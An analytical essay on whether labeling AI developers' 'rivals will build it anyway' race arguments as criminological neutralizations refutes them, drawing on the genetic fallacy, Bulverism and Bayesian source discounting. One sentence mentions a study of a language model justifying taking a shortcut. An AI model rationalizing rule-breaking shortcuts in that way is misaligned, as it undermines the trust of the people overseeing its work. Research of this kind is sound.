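# Whether Labeling a Justification a Neutralization Refutes It: The Case of AI Race Arguments

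## What it means to call a justification a neutralization

In criminology, a neutralization is a justification or excuse that lets people break a norm they still accept without feeling or attracting the full blame. The American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza introduced the idea in 1957 to explain how teenagers who mostly thought stealing was wrong could still steal. Later researchers applied it to adult offenses such as fraud and embezzlement.

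The idea also bears on a dispute about developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of their leaders say the technology could end in catastrophe, but they keep building it because, they argue, rivals will build it anyway. This race claim is a version of the competitive-pressure argument, which holds that an otherwise wrong or reckless act is permissible because rivals will do it anyway or will gain by it. Critics often dismiss the race claim as a rationalization, but even if they are right, it is unclear how much that weakens the argument.

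### A race claim and the charge against it

A clear recent example comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework by which Anthropic (2026) tries to limit catastrophic risks from its AI systems. Before Version 3 came out on 24 February 2026, the company had committed itself to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic explains the change by "a collective action problem". It argues that the overall risk depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. In a later copy of the policy, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers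 it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics were attacking this kind of reasoning before Anthropic wrote it into a policy. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, objected to the "veneer of inevitability" around artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level abilities across most domains). It argued that the belief that another company will build AGI if one does not gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands", and it asked who benefits. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a more personal version of the criticism. An imagined cynic says that developers assume someone else will build superintelligence, so they might as well get rich before they die. The essay rejects this as too simple a view of human psychology, but allows that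 there may be a grain of truth in it.

None of these critics uses the vocabulary of criminology, and published applications of Sykes and Matza's theory to the race claim are hard to find. Among the nearest work, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies the theory to AI models themselves, testing whether a language model's justifications for taking a shortcut match the categories criminologists use for human offenders. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), by Griffin, Green and Welie, is about the people who build AI, but it uses a framework from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. It draws on earlier studies to argue that these people do see themselves as responsible for more than their job description, but lack a robust community that could scrutinize the ethics of their choices. The first point matters here because people must accept a norm before they can neutralize it.

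### The theory

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that delinquents are at least partly committed to the rules they break. They were responding to the view that delinquents belong to a subculture that considers stealing and fighting right. If that were so, they reasoned, a young offender who got caught should feel indignant or like a martyr. Many feel guilt or shame instead, though Sykes and Matza cautioned that much of the evidence for this was clinical or impressionistic. Delinquents also tend to admire honest people, and they treat some people as off limits ("don't steal from friends"), which would be odd if they thought theft a virtue. Their families, even those that break the law themselves, usually tell them that delinquency is wrong.

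Sykes and Matza started from the observation that social norms almost always have exceptions. The rule against killing does not protect an enemy soldier in combat, but it protects him again once he is a prisoner. Criminal law likewise recognizes defenses such as necessity, insanity, compulsion and self-defense. They argued that much delinquency rests on an "unrecognized extension of defenses to crimes", meaning justifications that offenders accept but that the courts and most other people reject. In their account, offenders keep the rule but add an exception for themselves.

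Sykes and Matza proposed that a rationalization can come before an act, not only afterward to soothe the conscience, and that it makes the act possible by deflecting disapproval in advance. The Anthropic passage fits this timing rather well, since the company gave its reason for continuing before the situation it describes had come about. But a sensible contingency plan would also come first, so we can't distinguish the two by timing. A 2005 review by Maruna and Copes found neutralizations common among offenders, but whether they cause offenses remains in dispute even for ordinary crime.

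### The five techniques

Sykes and Matza sorted the justifications into five types and gave each a slogan. The last column compares them with the race claim.

| Technique | Slogan | What the offender claims | Likeness to the race claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it." | Outside forces drove me to it | Strong where a developer says the race leaves it no choice |
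| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody." | The act did no great harm | Partial: if rivals would create the same danger, ours adds little |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them." | The victim deserved it, or is too remote to count | Weak, though many of the people at risk are unknown to the developer |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me." | My accusers are hypocrites or act from spite | None in the claim itself, though a developer may add it |
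| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself." | A more pressing duty to others came first | Strong where a developer invokes its country, looser where it invokes everyone's safety |

Denial of responsibility is the match most people would notice. Sykes and Matza described a delinquent who sees himself as a "billiard ball," propelled by bad companions or a slum neighborhood into one situation after another. A company that describes the race as a force with its own momentum talks about itself in much the same way. Anthropic's passage doesn't quite do this, because it presents carrying on as a choice, and possibly the safer one.

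The appeal to higher loyalties also fits awkwardly. In the 1957 account, the offender sacrifices the demands of the larger society to those of a smaller group, such as a gang or a set of friends. Anthropic claims to take the "societal perspective", so the loyalty it invokes is to the larger group. A developer that put its own country's lead ahead of the safety of people everywhere would fit the original pattern better.

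A technique added later matches the race claim better than any of the original five. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes in its survey of the theory that the criminologist Minor proposed the "defense of necessity" in 1981. The survey also describes a 2019 scheme by Kaptein and van Helvoort, who reduced the list of techniques to four groups: distorting the facts, negating the norm, blaming the circumstances and hiding behind oneself. Anthropic's reasoning would go under blaming the circumstances. But Sykes and Matza also list necessity among the defenses that the criminal law recognizes. Courts sometimes accept this plea, so its appearance in a catalog of neutralizations can't show that it is a bad one.

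### Function and rejection, not falsity

Sykes and Matza call a justification a neutralization when someone uses it to excuse deviance and considers it valid, but the law or society rejects it. The justification need not be false. They wrote of the delinquent who blames his surroundings, "It is not the validity of this orientation that concerns us here"; they were interested in its function of deflecting blame. They made the same remark about the delinquent who calls the police corrupt and teachers unfair. Some police are corrupt, but the accusation helps to silence a bad conscience whether or not it is true.

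Sykes and Matza even pointed out that the delinquent's plea sounds like sociology. Scholars explain crime by poverty, neglect and bad company, and some young offenders had learned to explain it the same way. If the scholars are right about the causes, so are these offenders, though they may still be wrong to think the explanation clears them. Of the four groups of neutralizations in Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme, only "distorting the facts" has a name that implies falsehood.

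The philosopher Joseph Heath brought the theory into business ethics with *Business Ethics and Moral Motivation* (2008). He argued that each technique appeals to something that is sometimes a legitimate excuse. Accidents do happen, and some acts really do no harm, but offenders use these excuses too freely. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint and an embezzler who says his debts forced him both plead compulsion, so we have to look at the gun and the debts to tell the good plea from the bad one. Applied to AI, this means that the likenesses in the table are only a reason to examine a race claim closely.

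A self-interested remark is not always a neutralization. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, a page from an ethics program at the University of Texas, retells an exchange with a senior employee of an AI start-up who believed there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. When asked how he could go on helping to build it, he replied that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. His reply states a motive but offers no exception to a rule against endangering other people, so a critic has no argument to assess. The race claim does offer such an exception, which makes it both a better candidate for the label and harder to dismiss.

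Social rejection, the other half of the definition, is less clear in the AI case than it was for car theft. Sykes and Matza allowed that society sometimes sides with the delinquent, over truancy for instance, but the race claim has support at a much higher level. The AI Now Institute itself describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American firms, using investment and regulatory inaction to push them ahead of competitors in the race to AGI. If that is accurate, a large part of the legal system in question accepts the developers' reasoning, or something close to it. A critic may answer that the government is rationalizing too. Perhaps it is, but then the critic can no longer cite society's rejection to show that the race claim is a neutralization, and has to rely on their own judgment instead.

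### What the label presupposes

A justification can only be a neutralization if there is a violation to excuse. Sykes and Matza could take the violation for granted because their cases were theft, vandalism and assault, which the law condemned, as did most offenders. Whether building advanced AI is wrong is still disputed, and the race claim is one of the arguments in that dispute. A defender of the developers can argue that the comparison with ordinary crime fails here, because a developer who continues carefully violates no norm. If a would-be murderer stays home, the victim lives, but if one developer stops, another may build the same system with less care, leaving the people at risk no better off.

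Suppose a critic dismisses a race argument as a neutralization. The label applies only if the act is wrong even given the competitive pressure, which is what the two sides disagree about. The critic has therefore assumed that the defense fails and presented the assumption as a finding about the defender's psychology. This begs the question, and citing criminologists does not justify the assumption, because they never set out to judge whether the excuses were good.

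The critic can reduce the problem by naming a norm that the developer has already accepted. Nearly everyone agrees that one should not expose strangers to grave danger without strong reason. Anthropic's record supplies a more specific example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the new version as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he asks to what extent the company broke promises. Breaking a promise is wrong by default, so here the burden shifts to the company to justify the change. That doesn't prove the company acted wrongly, because changed circumstances sometimes release people from promises, and the company says its circumstances have changed in this way.

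The label also presupposes that the speaker accepts the norm. Sykes and Matza contrasted their delinquents with conscientious objectors and early Christian sects, who fully believed they were right to break the law and felt no guilt about it. Developers who sincerely think building AI is right would belong with the objectors. They could be dangerously mistaken, but the theory would not describe them, because they would have no disapproval of their own to neutralize. Anthropic is a mixed case. It still says that catastrophic risks need strong mitigation, which suggests it still accepts the norm, but it has rewritten the rule for what to do when the mitigation falls short.

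### Four questions

The word "rationalization" tends to run together four questions that call for different evidence.

1. What does the justification do for the speaker? It may ease a conscience, or hold off critics and regulators. This is the question Sykes and Matza studied.
2. Is it sincere? A justification is sincere if the speaker believes it.
3. Is it accurate? That depends on whether its factual claims are true, for example whether rivals would in fact carry on if one developer stopped.
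4. Does it justify the act? True factual claims may still fall short of this, as they do for the thief whose childhood really was miserable.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the fears of AI company chiefs are not a publicity stunt. He said they are desperate and would like something to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe this is possible. If he is right, their claim is sincere, but that doesn't show whether the race can be defused.

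The same words can also serve different functions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. So one company could make a statement honestly and another could use it as an excuse, and its factual content would be equally true or false in both cases.

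Someone who calls the race claim a neutralization has, at best, identified its function. Concluding that the claim is inaccurate, or that it fails to justify the act, requires a further premise linking an argument's origin or use to its merit. Without that premise, the inference is a genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim true or false by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth.

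## When the origin of an argument counts against it

The race claim is that rivals would build dangerous AI anyway. The bluntest attack on it mistakenly treats developers' financial motive for making the claim as proof that it is false. Developers may well be acting on that motive, since they will find it easier to attract investors and put off regulators if people believe that nobody can stop the race. But a rival's plans don't depend on who describes them, or why. It would be just as mistaken to call the race claim true because the people who make it are brilliant or brave.

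Still, the origin of a claim can affect how far we should believe it. Most people trust a mechanic's praise of a car more than a salesman's, because the salesman makes money from the sale. But it is hard to say how much a claim's origin should change our belief in it, and in which direction.

### Two names for the mistake

Between the two world wars, philosophers began to treat this as a separate mistake. In a 1926 review, Mortimer Adler accused Will Durant's popular *The Story of Philosophy* of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant putting psychology in place of logic. Many writers credit the name "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) explains that the term at first meant a technical confusion between the logical structure of a scientific theory and the history of its discovery.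 It later widened to cover almost any attempt to judge a belief by where it came from.

C. S. Lewis called this mistake Bulverism in a 1941 essay, which he expanded in 1944. He named it after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who overhears his father claiming that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anybody, because he can win over an audience by assuming that his opponent is wrong and explaining how the error came about. In *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), on the blog A Pilgrim in Narnia, Brenton Dickieson finds Bulverism in current phrases such as "fake news".

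Lewis objected mainly to explaining why someone holds a belief before showing that the belief is wrong. He imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the sums rather than study the man's state of mind. It makes sense to ask what led him astray only if the sums are wrong. By this rule, a critic may ask who benefits from the belief that rivals won't stop only after showing that the belief is mistaken.

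The rule works well for bank accounts because the figures are there to check. There is no complete set of figures for what a rival would do if one developer paused, since, as Anthropic itself concedes, the situation it fears has not arisen. Anyone who wants an answer has to rely partly on what informed people say, so why they say it does seem relevant.

### When a belief's causes bear on its truth

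Klement starts from the textbook view that only the content of a belief matters to its truth. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether a priest or a convict holds it. But he points out that a belief's causes are sometimes connected to its content. If the cat's being on the mat caused my belief that it is there, the belief must be true. This inference is valid but nearly circular, because I could hardly know that the cat caused my belief without already knowing where the cat was. A more useful version relies on a reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. A person with good eyesight who looks at a cat from a few feet away in daylight is almost always right about where it is, so we can infer that their belief is probably true. The facts that caused a belief can also support it indirectly by making it likely.

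A developer who wants to defend the race claim this way has some evidence. It sees a rival ordering chips, hiring researchers and announcing new models, and these things cause it to believe that the rival would press on. They make it likely that the rival means to continue as things stand, but they are weaker evidence that it would continue if others stopped, because a company that races only out of fear of its competitors would order just as many chips. The developer would do better to appeal to a reliable process, but it would then need a good record of predicting how rivals respond to restraint, and there has been little restraint for them to respond to.

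Arguments from origin to falsity have the same logical shape, but Klement thinks they rarely work. The facts that make a belief false could also cause it, as when an elaborate set of mirrors makes a cat under the mat appear to be on it. Something like this could happen between AI companies. A rival that would gladly stop if everyone did might claim that it won't, to get better terms, and a developer might believe it. The rival's willingness to stop would then have helped to cause the belief that it won't. But a critic who says this has happened needs evidence about that rival's bargaining, and the developer's profits don't provide that evidence.

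Otherwise the critic has to show that the belief came from an anti-reliable process, one that yields falsehoods much more often than truths. A teenager's determination to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe might qualify. Wishful thinking is unreliable but not anti-reliable. Klement groups it with asking a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is still right half the time. If a developer believes rivals won't stop because it wants to believe it, the belief may be no better than a guess. That leaves the race claim unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

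His remark about the eight-ball needs qualifying, because how often a careless method goes wrong also depends on the question. Klement allows that trusting an astrologer's very detailed predictions could be anti-reliable, but most detailed predictions about a person's life would be wrong no matter who made them. Similarly, if rivals nearly always stop when one developer stops, a developer who always says they won't will nearly always be wrong. But we would disbelieve the developer because of what we know about rivals. Its motive would explain the mistake, as Lewis allowed, but would not be further evidence that it was mistaken.

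The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of attacking a belief. A rebutting consideration is a reason to think it false, while an undercutting one only removes a reason to think it true. Suppose a vase looks red. If the potter tells us that she glazed it white, we have a reason to think it isn't red. If we discover that a red lamp is shining on it, we can no longer go by its appearance, but it may still be red. Learning that a developer profits from the race claim normally only undercuts it, as the lamp does. A signed offer from the rival to pause would rebut it, whoever was making money.

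### "The people who know believe it"

According to Klement, people use one kind of argument from origins more often than they notice. They look for the best explanation of why someone holds a belief, and if that explanation involves the belief's being true, they conclude that it is true. He calls this self-referential abduction, where abduction means reasoning to the best explanation. In his simplest example, he is sure that the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens but can't remember how he learned it. He knows that he doesn't form beliefs of this sort at random, so he probably read it in a newspaper or got it from some other decent source, and it is probably true.

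The same reasoning can support the race claim. The people who run the leading companies know the technology, the costs and one another, and many of them think their rivals would never stop. A defender can say the best explanation for this belief is that they have watched how their rivals behave, so the belief is probably right.

An argument of this kind depends on a claim about why people hold a belief, so a critic can fairly bring up motives and can defeat the argument with a better explanation of the belief. Klement notes that this reply may look exactly like a textbook genetic fallacy. Suppose someone argues that the story of Jesus must be true because whole communities have believed it for so long. A critic can answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. If the critic is right, that argument fails, though the story may still be true. A critic of the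 developers can likewise suggest that company leaders believe what lets them carry on, or that people who doubted the race claim tended not to join. If these factors explain the leaders' agreement better than their rivals' conduct does, we can no longer treat the agreement as evidence.

But an unflattering explanation of a belief has to be better than its rivals. Simple wishful thinking fits badly if, as David Krueger testified, company chiefs would like something to defuse the race, because people who want the race to end don't wish to believe that it can't. The belief could still be convenient because it spares them a painful decision. Sykes and Matza studied this sort of function in excuses, leaving aside whether the excuses were valid. This explanation is more complicated, though, and the critic would need evidence for it, of the kind psychologists gather when they test whether people's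 interests distort their beliefs. It would also help to ask whether people without a stake agree. If academics and the developers' own opponents expect rivals to carry on, salaries can't be the whole explanation, unless these people took the idea from the developers.

Defeating the argument from insiders also doesn't affect any other argument for the race claim. Klement describes a mathematician who has proved a surprising theorem and reassures himself that he seldom makes mistakes. The reassurance loses its force once somebody reminds him that he was tired and under pressure to publish, but the proof is as good or bad as before, and someone has to read it to find out which. Anthropic's policy also contains reasoning about what happens to safety if careful companies pause and careless ones don't, which a reader can assess without considering who wrote it. The premise that others would in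 fact press on is harder to assess by reasoning alone, and that is where the company's interest becomes relevant.

### Debunking arguments and their limits

Some philosophers think textbooks judge arguments from origins too harshly. A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological source, as Nietzsche and Freud did with religion. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives such arguments a general form. The first premise states what explains a person's belief, and the second states that this explanation is an "off-track" process, one that doesn't track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. An unjustified belief can still be true by luck, so even a successful argument of this form undercuts the belief without showing that it is false.

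In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry argues against treating the genetic fallacy as a fallacy. He agrees that origins sometimes don't matter. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this against smoking bans elsewhere, but we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking does harm. Someone who learned while drunk, or from a Nazi teacher, that there is no largest prime number is still justified in believing it if they have the proof at hand.

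Boudry argues that when a belief comes without a proof, as most do, it is very informative to know where it came from. At a Ouija séance, people rest their hands on a cup that seems to spell out messages from the dead. Psychologists explain the cup's motion by tiny muscle movements that the participants don't notice making. This explanation doesn't logically exclude ghosts, but few people who accept it would still take them seriously. In another of his examples, a friend insists that the CIA is tapping his phone, and we then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions. We would stop worrying about the CIA, even though it could still be listening.

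These examples are persuasive partly because ghosts and wiretaps are unlikely to begin with. Once we have explained away the only evidence for them, we return to our earlier opinion that they probably weren't there. Few people have such a firm earlier opinion about how a rival AI company would respond to a pause, and someone who started out undecided will be undecided again once the developer's word is explained away. Boudry himself says that debunking arguments are never deductively valid and that claiming otherwise would be a fallacy. Roger White was more doubtful about the whole approach. In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), he looked for a general principle by which learning the causes of a belief would undermine it, and found one harder to state than debunkers tend to suppose.

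A commenter on the post objected that Boudry confuses the truth of a belief with the quality of the reasoning behind it. A proof, the commenter wrote, "exposes the truth; it doesn't alter it." That seems right, and it makes Boudry's position easier to accept. The origin of a claim doesn't affect whether it is true, but it can matter a good deal to how confident we should be in it, unless we have good independent evidence.

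Part of the race claim is well supported, since several companies are clearly building advanced AI and spending heavily on it. It is much less clear what the others would do if one of them stopped, so on Boudry's reasoning the speaker's motives deserve some weight on that question. But a profit motive is not obviously an off-track process in Kahane's sense. A company loses money if it misjudges its competitors, so it has a strong reason to forecast their behavior correctly in private. Its public statements about them also have to serve its dealings with investors and governments, so the same motive can make those statements less reliable.

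### Putting numbers on an interested source

The theory of probability offers a way to say how much less. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, to work out how far an argument from a given source should move its audience. The result depends on how probable the claim was beforehand, on how likely we'd be to receive the evidence if the claim were true, and on how likely we'd be to receive it if the claim were false. If *h* is the claim and *e* the evidence, the theorem can be written as

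P(h | e) / P(not-h | e) = [P(h) / P(not-h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises our confidence in the claim, a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. When the evidence is somebody's statement, we have to ask how likely the person would be to make it if the claim were true and how likely if it were false.

Let *h* be the claim that a certain rival would proceed even if one developer stopped, and suppose we initially give *h* a probability of 50%. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration and don't estimate anyone's honesty.

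| Who says what | Chance of the statement if the rival would proceed | Chance if the rival would stop | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rival would proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested developer: "It would proceed" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Disinterested expert: "It would proceed" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Interested developer: "It would stop" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |

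The interested developer would say that the rival will proceed almost regardless of whether it is true. Hearing the developer say so therefore raises our estimate only from 50% to about 54%, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) is about 0.54. The disinterested expert would seldom say it if it were false, so the same statement from the expert raises our estimate to about 82%. Now suppose that we mistook the developer for the expert and then discovered its stake. Our estimate should fall from 82% to 54%, but not below the 50% we started from, because the discovery undercuts the testimony without being evidence that the claim is false. A reader who had other grounds for putting the probability at 90% would still put it at about 91% after hearing from the developer.

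Hahn and colleagues show how to build the source's reliability into these figures. The chance of hearing a report is an average of the chances that a reliable source and an unreliable one would give it, weighted by how likely the source is to be reliable. One way to arrive at the developer's 0.95 and 0.80 is to assume a 15% chance that it simply reports the truth and an 85% chance that it says whatever suits it, which will be "they would proceed" about 94% of the time. This also explains why, as they show, a partly reliable source can change our beliefs only by a limited amount. Even if the developer adds that it has seen the rival's secret plans, we stay at 54% if a developer saying whatever suits it would be just as likely to add that.

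Agreement between developers helps a little. If four of them independently reach the same view and state it, and the figures in the table apply to each, the probability rises to about 67%. If all four are repeating one rumor, their statements are little more evidence than one developer's would be.

An admission that the rival would stop is stronger evidence. Under the same assumptions, the developer will make this admission 20% of the time if the rival would stop, and only 5% of the time if the rival would proceed. So if we hear it, the probability that the rival would stop is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. The developer's bias makes its usual statement nearly worthless, but it also makes the admission informative, because an interested party has little reason to make it unless it is true. We should check that the admission is against the developer's interest, however. A developer that hoped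 to lead an industry-wide agreement, and to write its rules, might gain by saying that its rivals would join.

This result is consistent with one of Klement's examples, in which a politician takes a stand on gun control that costs her campaign money. He says it would be a fallacy to infer from her courage that she must be right. She has no special access to the correct answer about gun control, while a developer may have private information about a rival. The Bayesian result also shows only that a claim is more probable, not that it must be true. These calculations apply only to the factual part of the race claim, because a developer can't observe and report whether a rival's conduct would make it permissible to build something dangerous.

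The origin of a statement can also rebut it, if the speaker is more likely to say it when it is false. Hahn and colleagues mention the known liar, whose word should lead us to believe the opposite. Suppose that when an agreement to stop is within reach, a developer insists most loudly that its rivals would never stop, because that is when it has the most to lose. If it would say this with probability 0.60 when the rival would stop and 0.30 when it would not, hearing it should lower our estimate that the rival would proceed from 50% to about 33%. That would be a legitimate argument from the developer's motive to the falsity of its claim, but it requires evidence that the developer behaves this way. A general interest in continuing isn't enough, because the developer has that interest whether or not an agreement is close.

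### Evidence we can check, and evidence someone chose

So far we have considered statements that we have to take on trust. Suppose instead that the developer says a rival has contracted for a huge new supply of chips, and publishes the contract. The developer's interest matters as long as we take its word for the contract. Once we have checked that the document is genuine and read all of it, the developer's statement gives us no further information, and we can ignore its interest. In the notation above, if *e* is the contract and *s* the developer's statement about it, P(h | e, s) = P(h | e). Hahn and colleagues get the same result for a source that is certain to report correctly, because the term for reliability disappears from the calculation and only the evidence remains. When we check the evidence ourselves, we learn what such a source would have told us.

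We still have to decide what the contract is evidence for, since it might show only that the rival plans to expand, but that is also a question about the contract. Lewis's rule applies again here, with the added condition that the man's motives stop mattering once we can go through his accounts.

An important exception is that an interested party can choose what to show us. Its selection can mislead us even if every document it publishes is genuine and complete. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each piece of evidence about the rival points toward its proceeding with probability 0.7 if it would proceed and 0.4 if it would stop, independently of the others. A developer publishes three pieces, and all three point toward proceeding. If no other evidence exists, we should raise our probability that the rival would proceed from 50% to about 84%.

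But suppose that the developer holds ten pieces and publishes three favorable ones whenever it has at least three. Then we learn only that at least three of the ten were favorable. The probability of that is over 0.99 if the rival would proceed and about 0.83 if the rival would stop, so our probability that it would proceed should rise only to about 55%, much the same as if we had only the developer's word. If the seven unpublished pieces all pointed the other way, the full file would put that probability at about 4%. Nothing the developer published was false, and checking the three documents more carefully wouldn't have helped. We would need to see the whole file, or have somebody with different interests pick from it.

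A developer may argue that no rival would stop because none has shown any willingness to. Logicians call this an argument from ignorance, and Hahn and colleagues argue that its strength depends on how many chances the missing evidence had to turn up. The lack of proof that ghosts don't exist is weak evidence that they do, but fifty studies with no sign of side effects are stronger evidence that a drug has none, because side effects would probably have appeared in some of them. The absence of willing rivals is weak evidence if nobody has made them a serious offer, and stronger evidence if several people have made good offers and been refused. A company that would rather not find a willing partner may not look very hard, so its failure to find one is weaker evidence than a neutral mediator's would be.

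Reasoning can be just as selective. The commenter on the Blog of the APA imagined a question on which a clever person could build an equally strong case for either side, but everyone who builds one favors the same side. Their bias doesn't make their cases wrong, but the existence of those cases gives us no reason to move toward the conclusion, since they would exist whether or not it were true. Companies employ people to think about strategy and policy, so a persuasive essay in favor of continuing isn't surprising by itself. This matters most for loose arguments, which we can judge only by how plausible they sound. When an argument is tight and we can check its premises, we can evaluate it without considering where it came from.

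### How people weigh attacks on a source

People seem to reason in roughly this way without doing the arithmetic, at least in simple cases. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales, roughly 16 to 18 years old, short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another. In one, Dave says that a new drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. He cites either one experiment or fifty, and he read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. The better source and the larger number of experiments each raised the ratings. Together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the Bayesian account predicts, although this extra effect was much smaller than either separate effect.

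Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, tested an attack on the source more directly. They studied the argument that a policy is bad because Hitler favored it, which they treat as a special case of the ad hominem, an attack on the person instead of the claim. In two of their three experiments they asked participants for the relevant probabilities, and in the third they supplied frequencies. From these they calculated how convincing the argument should be, without adjusting the model to fit the answers. The participants' own ratings came close to the calculated values. So participants weighed the argument by how much they could infer about the policy from Hitler's approval, rather than simply accepting it or dismissing it as a fallacy.

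An attack on a witness in a dispute is closer to the developers' case. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* describes an experiment on how much people change their beliefs after such an attack. The experiment partly tested the pragma-dialectical theory of argument, which judges personal attacks by whether they break the rules of a fair discussion. The theory couldn't account for the results. People were extremely sensitive to whether the attack had any bearing on the truth, and the paper concludes that they probably can't suppress this sensitivity, even in a courtroom.

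These findings suggest that people who hear that a developer profits from the race claim can, in principle, discount it by no more than a sensible amount. They don't show that people do so in a heated public argument. A circular email is a poor source for reasons that have little to do with motive, and nobody in these experiments had a career or a cause at stake. People also tend to lower their opinion of a source when it makes a claim they find surprising. That is often reasonable, since a source that says unlikely things is probably less reliable. But someone who already rejects the race claim will then tend to trust developers less for making it, and may cite that distrust as a reason to reject it.

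### Critics have interests too

The same calculation applies to anyone with a stake in the answer, not just developers, and many critics of the race claim have one. An author who warns about AI sells more books if the warning alarms people. An advocacy group depends on donors who share its view, and a company that has fallen behind in the race would gain from a pause. The stake needn't be financial, since a researcher who has said for years that rivals would cooperate may find it painful to admit that they wouldn't.

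Suppose that a critic with such a stake would say "the rival would stop" with probability 0.95 if that were true and 0.80 if it were false. These are the developer's figures in reverse, so hearing the critic raises our probability that the rival would stop from 50% to about 54%. If the developer and the critic both speak, their statements cancel out and we are back at 50%. A reader who discounts only the developer will lean toward the critic's view without having learned anything about the rival. Lewis saw this asymmetry as the point of the maneuver. In a passage quoted by a commenter on A Pilgrim in Narnia, he says the Bulverist tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons", while crediting his own side with reasons.

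The same rule can lead to different discounts for the two sides. A developer with billions of dollars at stake may have a stronger motive than a professor with a reputation to protect, and it may also know much more about its rivals. Either difference would change the probabilities, and each has to be argued for in the particular case. Even if the developer's interest is larger, the critic's interest still calls for a discount, though a smaller one.

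The rule about admissions also applies to critics. If a critic who wants all developers to stop concedes that a particular rival would carry on regardless, we should give that concession more weight than the same claim from a developer. We should also be as cautious about evidence selected by a critic as about evidence selected by a developer. Three genuine quotations from a rival's executives in favor of a pause don't tell us much if the critic went through a hundred interviews to find them.

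## Excuses that are sincere or accurate

A student who hands in an essay late and blames a sick dog has made an excuse, whether or not the dog was sick. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Why My Paper is Late* (2014) uses cases like this to distinguish excuses from justifications. People who make excuses concede that they did something wrong but argue that it doesn't reflect their character, while people who offer justifications argue that the act was acceptable, perhaps because the test was unfair. An excuse can put some distance between the person and the outcome whether it is true or a lie.

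Criminologists learn about neutralizations mostly from offenders, who have an obvious interest in looking less guilty. Sykes and Matza, who proposed the original theory, leaned toward believing offenders about their own minds. They defined a neutralization as a justification that the delinquent himself regards as valid, and they warned against dismissing young offenders' guilt as a show for the authorities. A story invented only for the police wouldn't quiet the offender's conscience, so it would count as a neutralization only in the looser sense that it may deflect other people's blame. A critic who applies the term to AI developers in its original sense therefore implies that they believe the race claim, and can't also accuse them of making it up.

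### What five decades of research found

The 2005 review by the criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes covers five decades of research on neutralization theory. They considered the theory popular but badly underdeveloped, with few links to related work in psychology. They blamed the mixed evidence for it partly on researchers who had treated it as a theory of why people start committing crimes. They thought this made the theory hard to test and made little sense, since they couldn't see how anyone could neutralize something before doing it. They proposed that neutralizations help to explain why some offenders persist and others stop.

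People can excuse an act while they are still considering it, so the puzzle isn't a logical one. Someone planning to cheat on their taxes, for example, can decide beforehand that the government wastes the money. But the proposal about persistence does fit the evidence better. According to Dickinson and Jacques (2019), in *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, studies have given only limited support to the idea that offenders neutralize before their first offense. Researchers now suspect that excuses usually follow the first offense and make later offenses easier. If so, the same excuse can come after one offense and before the next. *Neutralization* (2021), a handbook chapter, finds that neutralizations play an important role in the decision to offend, but it lists whether they come before the act as one of the theory's unresolved issues.

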